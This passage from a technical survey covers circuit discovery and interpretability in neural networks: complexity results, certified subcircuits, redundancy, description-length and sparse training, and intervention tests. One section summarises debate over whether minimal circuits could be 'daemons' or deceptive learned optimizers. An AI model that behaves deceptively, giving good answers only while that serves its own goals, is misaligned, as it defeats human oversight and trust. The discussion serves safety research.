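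Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two columns partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified version of a network matches it on the tested inputs but not on others. This is plausible, but a worst-case theorem cannot show why a particular circuit failed. Testing too few inputs can produce the same illusion even when the problem is easy to solve.

### An easier target

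Despite these results, automated methods do find circuits in trained networks. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published a method that goes through a network's components and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimum subcircuits in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it succeeds because it solves the easier problem of finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient subcircuit with one identified unit whose removal breaks it.

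The search for a quasi-minimal circuit starts by putting the network's units in some order. Removing them one at a time would give a chain of nested subsets, from the whole network down to the empty set. The whole network works and, unless the behaviour is trivial, the empty set does not, so at some step in the chain, removing one more unit breaks a working subcircuit. Binary search can find such a step without testing every subset.

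Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that is convenient for trying this out. It has two input bits and six parts, and its output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Part A is x₂, B and C are both x₁, D and E are both x₁ XOR x₂, and F is always 0. B cancels C and D cancels E, so the output is x₂. Removing the parts from last to first gives this chain:

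| Parts removed | Parts left | Output | Still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E, F | x₂ | Yes |
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | x₂ | Yes |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | x₁ | No |
| 3 | A, B, C | x₂ | Yes |
| 4 | A, B | x₁ XOR x₂ | No |
| 5 | A | x₂ | Yes |
| 6 | None | 0 | No |

At the start of the search, the network is known to work with no parts removed and to fail with all six removed. The search tests the midpoint, three removed, and the network works. The midpoint between three and six, rounded down, is four, and with four removed the network fails. Since three and four are consecutive, the search stops. It returns A, B and C, and removing C breaks the circuit.

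The result is far from the minimum, because A alone is enough. C matters only because it cancels B, which is still in the circuit. A different order can give a worse result. With the order E, D, C, B, A, F, the search tests the network with three parts removed and then with one removed. Both tests fail, so it returns all six parts, with E as the breaking point. A quasi-minimal circuit can therefore be the entire network, and its one certified unit may do nothing useful.

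This search needs about ten tests for a network with 1,000 units, while removing units one by one takes 1,000. If the circuit only has to match the network on a single input, each test is one run of the network, so the whole search takes polynomial time. If it has to match on every input, each test is an equivalence check, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether another method could find a quasi-minimal circuit quickly.

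With more tests, a program can get a stronger guarantee. It can keep trying to remove single units until every remaining one is essential, which takes at most about n²/2 tests for n units. In the toy network, A, B and C meet this condition because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, yet removing B and C together leaves A, which works alone. B and D form a minimal subcircuit, since neither works alone, but it is twice the size of the minimum subcircuit, A.

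According to Hadad and colleagues, this problem disappears if adding parts to a working subcircuit never breaks it. A single pass that removes parts one at a time then always ends with a minimal subcircuit. The toy network violates this condition, because A works alone but A and B together do not.

### Certifying a subcircuit over a region

Most circuit discovery methods test a subcircuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues replace this test with a proof that covers a continuous region of inputs. They use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose. To compare a subcircuit with the full network, they connect both to the same input and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

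In their experiments with classifiers, the region contains every image that differs from a test image by at most ε in each pixel. The verifier must prove that the two scores for the correct class stay within a tolerance δ of each other. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, ε is 0.01 and δ is 2. The search removes one part at a time and accepts a removal only if the verifier certifies it. Each subcircuit must pass verification in the regions around three test images, which for the classifiers all belong to the same class.

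Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using only the test images. The table gives average sizes and times, and its fourth column gives the share of test-only subcircuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Network | Parts | Size, tests only | Share that held | Size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
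| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Photographs in ten classes | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The test-only searches took less than a second on average. The certified subcircuits are only slightly larger, so the guarantee mostly adds computing time. Each verifier query was limited to 45 seconds, and the comparison excludes the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier could not determine whether a test-only subcircuit met the guarantee.

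These regions are tiny, and the certified subcircuits get larger as the regions do. On the digit network, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average certified subcircuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. A certificate for three images and their close neighbours is therefore no evidence that the same few neurons recognise digits in general. The guarantee also limits only the change in one score, so the top-ranked answer can still change. In a separate run, Hadad and colleagues required the winning class to stay ahead of the runner-up. The certified subcircuits then averaged 12.0 neurons. Those found by testing averaged 5.2, and 73% of them met this requirement.

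Those certificates apply when every removed part is set to 0. A second type holds for any values the removed parts could take on images in the region, so the result does not depend on an arbitrary choice of values. Subcircuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network. This certification took an average of 90 minutes for the network with 72 filters.

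Requiring both types of robustness can also ensure that adding parts never breaks a subcircuit, so the one-pass search finds a minimal subcircuit. The proof assumes that different parts of the network can take their possible values in any combination. This is a strong assumption because, for example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can each be positive, but never for the same x.

If adding parts never breaks a subcircuit, it is sometimes possible to prove that a subcircuit is the smallest one that works. A group of parts is blocking if removing it from the full network breaks the behaviour. Every working subcircuit must then contain at least one part from each blocking group. If the blocking groups include {P}, {Q, R} and {Q, S}, any working subcircuit needs P and at least one other part. If P and Q work by themselves, no smaller subcircuit exists. Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of digits,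 considering blocking groups of up to three neurons. In some runs, the lower bound matched the size of the subcircuit found by the one-pass search. A network of 31 neurons has only 4,991 groups of up to three neurons to check, but the number rises quickly for larger networks.

### From test images to every input

The number of parts a model needs can depend heavily on which inputs are considered. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured this for a digit classifier small enough to analyse completely. The classifier is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of tests on the image. Each image consists of 16 blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. Simas removed blocks of the input rather than internal units, but asked a similar question, whether the remaining parts still determine the model's answer.

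On 510 distinct images held out from training, 11 blocks are enough to determine every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of brightness levels, every block except the one in the bottom left corner is needed, for a total of 15. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

The tree has 121 leaves, or end points, each of which gives a single prediction for a simple range of values in each block. A block is necessary if two leaves with different predictions have ranges that overlap in every other block. Checking whether a block is necessary therefore meant comparing 7,260 pairs of leaves instead of doing 4.3 billion runs.

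Many of the 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like handwriting, so 15 blocks may be more than necessary in practice. But 11 may not be enough for real digits outside the 510 images. The classifier is weak, with an accuracy of 76.7%, although the comparison concerns only whether its predictions change.

Simas proves that when every combination of input values is allowed, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set of inputs, consisting of those that can individually change the answer. When only a restricted list of combinations is allowed, there may be several. For example, the 510 images have five smallest sets, each of 11 blocks. A network may also have several valid circuits of internal units for one behaviour, even when every input is allowed. The toy network has five minimal subcircuits: {A}, {B, D}, {B, E}, {C, D} and {C, E}.

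### Certifying a single removal

Finding a small circuit is hard partly because there are so many subsets to search, but even checking whether one part can be removed can be hard. Simas proves that when a Boolean circuit describes the model, deciding whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete. A slightly simplified version of the proof starts with a logical formula φ and adds one extra bit, s. The model outputs 1 if s is 0, and the value of φ if s is 1. If φ is true under every assignment, the model always outputs 1 and s is unnecessary. If some assignment makes φ false, changing s on that assignment changes the output, so s is needed. Deciding whether s can be removed therefore means deciding whether φ is always true, which is coNP-complete.

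The same holds for a single unit inside a ReLU network. In the earlier network that computes f(x) + g(x), removing the unit g leaves the output unchanged on every bit string exactly when the underlying 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment.

A search that must preserve the output on every input may need a check like this for each unit it tries to remove. The decision tree avoided the problem because it divides all its inputs among 121 leaves. The linear regions of a ReLU network can be used the same way, but even a modest network can have too many to list.

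## Why trained networks are rarely minimal

Ordinary training has no step that removes units the network does not need, so a trained network can compute a simple function and still have removable parts.

### The loss depends only on the outputs

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little to reduce the loss. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if one has a thousand times as many units.

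If a ReLU unit outputs 0 on every training example, small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, so gradient descent does not change them. The unit may still be active on other inputs. For example, the AND unit that makes a 64-bit adder wrong on a single input pair would almost certainly remain after further training on correct sums.

Gradient descent does not merge duplicate units. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same updates at every step and stay identical. Training usually starts from random weights, so exact duplicates are rare, but the loss does not penalize near-duplicates.

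### Spare units make training easier

Developers set a network's width before training, usually without knowing how many units the task needs. A network that is too narrow cannot fit the examples, so developers tend to choose a generous width.

A ReLU network with n − 1 hidden units can fit any n examples with different inputs, whether or not the examples follow a rule. Some weighted sum t of the inputs has a different value on each example, so plotting the correct outputs against t gives n points that a network can join with straight lines. The network needs one unit for the first line and at most one for each later change of slope, so 1,000 examples require at most 999 units.

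Finding the fewest units that fit is much harder. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether even two hidden units are enough. Their networks use threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of dividing n people into two teams so that no group on a given list ends up entirely on one team. The network has one input bit per person, and it has to fit these examples:

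- All bits are 0, and the correct output is 1.
- Only one person's bit is 1, and the correct output is 0. There is one such example for each person.
- The bits of one listed group are 1, and the correct output is 1. There is one such example for each group.

Suppose the output unit computes the AND of the two hidden units. Each one-person example must turn off at least one hidden unit, and that unit determines the person's team. The all-zeros example must leave both units on, so both thresholds are negative. A person who turns a unit off has a weight no greater than that unit's threshold. If a whole group were on one team, its weights would add up to no more than the negative threshold, so the unit would turn off and the network would wrongly output 0. A network that fits the examples therefore gives a valid division into teams.

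Conversely, a valid division gives suitable weights. Each team's unit has weight −1 for its members, weight n for everyone else and a threshold of −1/2. Blum and Rivest add further examples to handle output units that compute functions other than AND.

With n hidden units, the problem is easy to solve. Unit i gets weight −1 for person i, weight 1 for everyone else and a threshold of −1/2. The AND of these units fits every example if each group has at least two members.

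*On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) reviews later results for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Goel and colleagues proved in 2021 that fitting data exactly with k such units is NP-hard for every k ≥ 2. In general, training these networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any problem in NP. Doron-Arad proves that training is also NP-hard when each weight must come from a short list of values, even with one input, one hidden unit and one output.

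These theorems concern the worst case, and data from a simple algorithm may be easier to fit with few units. But gradient descent does not minimize the number of units, because it leaves the network's width fixed.

### Weight decay can favour duplicates

Many developers add a penalty for large weights. The most common is weight decay, which is roughly equivalent to adding a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. It shrinks the weights of units that contribute nothing, so it removes one kind of waste. However, it can also give several copies of a unit a smaller total penalty than one copy.

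For example, take a network that computes 4 tanh(x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With one hidden unit, the incoming weight is 1 and the outgoing weight is 4, so the squares add up to 1 + 16 = 17. Splitting the unit in two gives

2 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x),

which is the same function, but the squares now add up to 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. With k equal copies, the total is k + 16/k. It is smallest at k = 4, where every weight is 1 and the total is 8. Weight decay therefore favours four units where one would do.

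ReLU units behave differently because the input and output weights of a single unit can be balanced against each other. The unit 4 ReLU(x) also has a total squared weight of 17, but 2 ReLU(2x) computes the same function with a total of 8. Two units with all their weights equal to √2 also have a total of 8, so weight decay penalizes one unit and two equally.

Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1 regularisation) does favour a single tanh unit in this example, by 5 to 6. But this penalty also measures the size of weights rather than the information in them. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The second is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes longer to write than 1/10. In principle, the digits of one small weight could store an entire training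 set.

### Finding redundant units after training

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, a program can find all exact redundancy quickly. Each unit contributes a · tanh(bx + c) to the output. Sussmann proved in 1992 that such a network has more units than it needs exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- A unit's outgoing weight a is 0.
- A unit's incoming weight b is 0, so its output is constant.
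- Two units have the same b and the same c.
- One unit's b and c are the negatives of another's.

The last condition matters because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) turns the four conditions into an algorithm that moves constant units into the output bias, merges units that match, and deletes any merged unit whose total outgoing weight is 0. For h units, this takes time proportional to h log h, and the result has the fewest units possible for a network of this kind.

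Take this network of five units:

2 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(x + 1) + tanh(2x) + 5 tanh(1)

The first three units merge into one with outgoing weight 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, so all three can be removed. The last unit contributes a constant, about 3.81. This leaves one unit and a bias, tanh(2x) + 3.81. As with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), deleting any single unit from the original network would have changed the output.

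Two trained weights are almost never exactly equal, so exact redundancy is rare. A more realistic question is whether a network is close to a compressible one. Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each weight and bias by at most ε can produce a network whose function needs only r units.

The hard part is deciding which units to merge. Suppose three units have the same bias, their incoming weights are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and ε is 0.01. All three can move to 1.01 and merge. A simple greedy method starts a group at 1.00, adds 1.01 and rejects 1.02 as too far away, so it finds two groups instead of one. When the biases also differ, each unit is a point in the plane, and the task is to cover all the points with as few fixed-size squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows how to arrange points so that a small cover exists exactly when a given logical formula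 is satisfiable.

The points in that proof lie in contrived positions, and Farrugia-Roberts warns against reading too much into a worst-case result. The greedy method takes time proportional to at most h² and always gives a valid upper limit on the number of units needed. Some evidence also suggests that trained networks contain such redundancy. In 2021 Casper and colleagues found many units with weak or correlated outputs, and could delete or merge them without much effect on performance.

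A network can also be compressible without having weights close to those of a smaller network, because very different weights can compute similar functions. Deeper networks have further kinds of redundancy that nobody has fully catalogued, and finding even exact redundancy is coNP-hard for deep ReLU networks. When the redundancy is only approximate, merging units changes the outputs slightly, and a proof of accuracy would have to account for that change.

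### Rewarding short descriptions

If ordinary training doesn't reward small networks, an obvious remedy is to use an objective that does. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data given the model. A more complicated network is therefore better only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

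Abudy and colleagues tested this on small recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. For each language they had a perfect network, one that gives every possible next symbol its true probability, which they had either built by hand or taken from an earlier search. They included it among the starting candidates of a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes networks and keeps those with better scores. If the scoring rule favours correct solutions, the search should end with a network that is at least as good.

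The table gives the final network's description length and, in brackets, how much worse its test score is than the best possible. L2 regularisation penalises squared weights, as weight decay does.

| Language | Perfect network | MDL | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's followed by as many b's | 139 bits | 139 bits (0.1%) | 460 bits (0.2%) | 600 bits (11.4%) |
| Matched brackets, one type | 113 bits | 113 bits (0.1%) | 753 bits (7.5%) | 1,140 bits (10.7%) |
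| Matched brackets, two types | 579 bits | 327 bits (2.0%) | 1,629 bits (16.1%) | 2,248 bits (21.3%) |
| A fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits (2.0%) | 1,215 bits (12.6%) | 1,330 bits (21.0%) |

Under the usual penalties, the search moved from the perfect network to larger ones that fitted chance patterns in the training sample. Under MDL, it kept the perfect network or stayed much closer to it. The result for one type of bracket is weaker evidence for MDL, because an earlier search under MDL had found that perfect network.

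The last two rows show that a short description does not guarantee correctness. In both, MDL roughly halved the network's length but slightly worsened its test score. The training data did not contain enough evidence to justify the extra bits a perfect solution needed. When the search could change only weights and biases, MDL kept a perfect score for two types of brackets, with a network of 490 bits.

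Gradient descent also moved away from perfect solutions when Abudy and colleagues started training at perfect weights on three of the languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. For the language of a's and b's, the network's description grew from 274 bits to between 5,524 and 5,854. Much of this growth probably reflects weights changing from simple fractions to long decimals. With no penalty, the test score barely changed. For the language with one type of bracket, the score went from 0.8% worse than the best possible to 5.0% worse with L1 and 4.4% worse with L2. They used one random seed and one penalty strength, and a milder penalty might have worsened the scores less.

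Gradient descent could not be used with the MDL score, because description length does not change smoothly with the weights. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.5001 makes the description jump in length, since the weight must be encoded as 5001/10,000 instead of 1/2. The genetic searches used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer.

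Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic. They show how to translate any program in it into a ReLU network with a short description. They prove that if random examples come from such a program, then with high probability, among the networks that fit them, the one with the shortest description is also correct on nearly all other inputs.

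If the true program corresponds to a network with a description of at most 1,000 bits, the shortest network that fits 100,000 random examples is almost certainly right on more than 99% of inputs. That shortest network also has a description of at most 1,000 bits, and at most 2^1001 networks (about 10^301) do. Each network that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs has a probability of at most 0.99^100,000, or about 10^−436, of fitting all the examples, so it is extremely unlikely that any network this short and this inaccurate fits them all.

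In one application, the program checks whether a number up to N is prime. About √N · ln N random examples are enough to reduce the error rate to around 1/√N. For N = 10^12, ignoring constant factors, this is 28 million examples and an error rate of one in a million. This is a strong guarantee for a network that nobody designed to detect primes, but it allows about a million wrong answers, so it does not establish functional equivalence.

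The theorem also assumes that someone has found the shortest network, but it gives no method for finding it, and gradient descent does not search for it. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies a similar idealised learner, which goes through programs from simplest to most complex and stops at the first that fits the data. The paper uses this learner to avoid analysing gradient descent, which is difficult even for 2-layer networks. Going through all descriptions of up to 1,000 bits is impossible in practice. Even measuring the description length of an ordinary trained network is an unsettled problem, according to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026).

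The network with the shortest description is not necessarily the one with the fewest units. Chatterjee and Sudijono allow a description to state a repeated pattern once, with the number of repetitions, so describing a thousand identical units takes only a few more bits than describing one.

### A bias towards simple functions

Some researchers argue that training favours simplicity even without an explicit reward for it. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite several studies in which networks with random weights tended to compute functions of low complexity, and others that found a similar tendency in networks trained by gradient descent. This would help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples often do well on new inputs instead of memorising. Abudy and colleagues are sceptical, and suggest that gradient descent may generalise only because it fails to minimise the loss completely.

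Even if the bias toward simple functions is real, it concerns the function a network computes, and a simple function can have a wasteful implementation. For example, a network might have 100 weights of 8 bits each. A simple function might require particular values for 20 of them and work with any values for the other 80, perhaps because those weights feed units whose outgoing weights are 0. If a complicated function requires particular values for all 100, random weights are 2^640 times as likely to produce the simple function.

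But among the settings that give the simple function, only one in 2^640 has 0 for all 80 spare weights. The function is likely because the spare weights can take any value, so a typical network that computes it contains many arbitrary numbers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) relates the two ideas formally. Other things being equal, the larger the region of similar networks around a trained one, the fewer bits it takes to describe that region. This description doesn't specify the exact weights, so it can be short even if the network is large.

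Gradient descent does not pick weights at random, so these numbers only illustrate the logic. In a real example, the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues performed slightly better when everything outside its five key frequencies was removed.

### Rewarding sparse weights

Another way to encourage simplicity is to limit the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to 0, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

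They then used mean ablation to look for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

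Even these models are not minimal. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine of them. The automatic search also left in some nodes that had almost no effect, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. In a few cases they combined nodes that seemed to duplicate one another.

A small circuit can also implement the wrong algorithm. To decide whether a list is nested, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text instead of counting the brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a long enough list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

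A network with few connections can still have many units. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the method stopped giving readable circuits beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Both problems remained a year later, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

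*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In each layer of the paper's small model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at once. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. This approach also needs spare width. By the paper's fitted formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without losing performance requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide.

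Other work on weight sparsity has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), models with 75% of their weights set to 0 stayed accurate on the original family of tasks, but average accuracy fell after supervised training on a broader range of tasks.

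Drori (2026, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*) found that searching for the smallest circuit can give misleading results. He replicated the main OpenAI results, then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. A circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes. On another task, the search often returned a circuit that failed completely on a type of prompt the full model usually got right. Drori attributes these problems to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

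### Smallest circuits and unwanted optimisers

Some AI safety researchers have asked whether the smallest circuit for a task would also be safe. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, his term for a program that has its own goals and gives good answers only because that currently serves them. In other circumstances, a daemon might give harmful answers.

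Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task cannot be a daemon. A daemon uses gates to work out whether it should answer well, so a circuit that skipped this step and simply answered well would be smaller.

This intuition is hard to prove, partly because "daemon" has no precise definition. The natural approach is to find a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit for the same problem. But Christiano points out that cryptography could scramble the daemon so that no efficient procedure could separate the useful computation from the rest. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show this without an efficient way to construct it.

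Evan Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can behave deceptively. If a circuit has to handle a huge variety of tasks, such as classifying images according to whatever labelled examples come with them, storing a separate solution for each task would take too many gates. The smallest circuit may therefore contain a learning algorithm that finds and runs a solution for each new task. These solutions need not be as small as possible, even though the circuit is. If the solution for even one task is deceptive, the circuit behaves deceptively on that task.

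The formal part of the argument combines all the tasks into one that begins by choosing a task at random. The smallest circuit that performs well on average over the separate tasks is then the smallest circuit for the combined task. This step is sound, but the conclusion also assumes, without proof, that the smallest circuit would learn and that its learning would sometimes produce deception.

One commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they do not know how to write the solution directly, whereas the smallest circuit might contain good direct rules for every task. Hubinger answered that some families of tasks are too varied for such rules. For example, it is hard to imagine a much better way to find the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function than a search like gradient descent. Another commenter observed that the proof never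 uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work equally well for any other property.

Neither answer settles whether a trained network is safe. If Christiano's intuition is right, it rules out deception only in circuits of minimum size. Training rarely produces such circuits, and nobody has a practical way to confirm that a large network is one. Christiano did not think the question was very important in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity rather than the fewest computational steps. If Hubinger is right, the smallest circuits for some very broad tasks behave deceptively, but this is little evidence about any particular network or about narrow tasks such as addition. The smallest circuit for adding two numbers is the schoolbook one, which has no goals. A trained network that adds correctly on every test may have thousands more units than addition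 requires, and neither argument limits what those units do on other inputs.

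## Telling which of several algorithms a network uses

Two algorithms can give the same output on every input and still work differently. To find the largest of four numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, a scan compares the first two, then the larger of those with the third, and then the larger of those with the fourth. A tournament finds the larger of the first two and the larger of the last two, and then compares the results. Proving that a network gives the same outputs as these algorithms doesn't show which one it uses, because they differ only in their intermediate values. The tournament computes max(x₃, x₄), while the scan computes max(x₁, x₂, x₃).

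### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues described their modular-addition network as adding rotations. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that some used another method. Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. With modulus 12, as on a clock face, each step is 30°, so 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°.

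The clock method adds the two angles by multiplying the coordinates of the two points, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The result is the point at 180°, which stands for 6.

The pizza method finds the midpoint of the two points without multiplying one input by the other. For 2 and 4, the midpoint lies at 90°. For 1 and 5, it lies at the same angle but closer to the centre. For 8 and 10, whose sum is also 6 modulo 12, it lies at 270°. Doubling 90° gives 180°, and doubling 270° gives 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, so all three pairs give 6. ReLU units can approximate the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

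This method fails when the two points are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With modulus 59 no two points are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks reduce this problem by combining several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it added 32.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

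In the pizza method, the score for the correct answer shrinks as the two points move apart, while in the clock method it does not depend on their distance. For a perfectly accurate network whose attention was held constant, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with ordinary attention, also perfectly accurate, did not show the pizza pattern, and Zhong and colleagues classified it as using the clock method.

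Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this classification in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained hundreds of networks and analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together. In the supposed clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, the weighted sums entering the first layer of ReLU units formed the same flat disc as in the pizza networks. They also prove that the clock's arrangement cannot arise when these sums meet certain conditions, which the trained networks almost always did. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

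If they are right, the account by Nanda and colleagues probably needs revising too, even though its formula fits their network's scores well. Researchers took more than two years to reach this point, even though the networks had only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs and every weight was open to inspection.

Which algorithm a network uses also depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract method that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of answers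 that are close together on its circle, and only the correct answer scores highly on all the circles. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm at this level but differ in the steps that carry it out, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm has to specify which steps it is about.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Zhong and colleagues' measurements apply only to modular addition. Causal abstraction provides a general test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops it as a foundation for this kind of research. The test treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones by a rule. The researcher assigns each variable its own group of units and a map from those units' activations to the variable's value. Some units may remain unassigned. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the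 algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which replaces a value with the one it takes on another input. Suppose a researcher thinks a network finds the maximum of four numbers by tournament, and that a unit u holds q = max(x₃, x₄). The main input is (3, 7, 5, 2), and the replacement value for u comes from the input (8, 1, 2, 3).

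1. In the algorithm, q is 3 on the second input.
2. With q fixed at 3, the algorithm's output on the main input is max(7, 3) = 7.
3. The researcher runs the network on the second input and records the value of u.
4. The researcher runs the network on the main input with u fixed at the recorded value, and checks whether the output is 7.

If the network uses a tournament, u is 3 and the output is 7. If it uses a scan instead, and u holds max(x₁, x₂, x₃), the recorded value is 8. The network then compares 8 with x₄ = 2 and outputs 8 rather than 7, which shows that the tournament hypothesis is wrong.

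One successful test is weak evidence, because it may not distinguish between the algorithms. If the replacement value comes from (1, 4, 9, 6) instead, the recorded value is 9 in both cases, and both networks output 9. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Testing every pair for the network that adds modulo 113 would take 12,769², or about 163 million, interventions per variable. For larger input sets, researchers test a sample of the pairs.

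### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They call such an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics for a quantity that the data can determine uniquely. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units each that computed the XOR of two bits.

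They first looked for subcircuits that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in these subcircuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subcircuit, or 45,543 in total. There are so many partly because a unit can take more than two values. For example, a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ can be 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and AND if only 2 does.

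They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that might implement each one. One algorithm checks that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits are not both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and accepts either. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 successful placements in total.

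As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number. Preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all four formulas that passed. Two of them, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", are the same formula rewritten, and they use the same units with 0 and 1 swapped. Some of the other ambiguity arises because two units in that network both compute OR, and either can fill the role. But the two algorithms tested on the first network have different intermediate steps, and the test accepted both.

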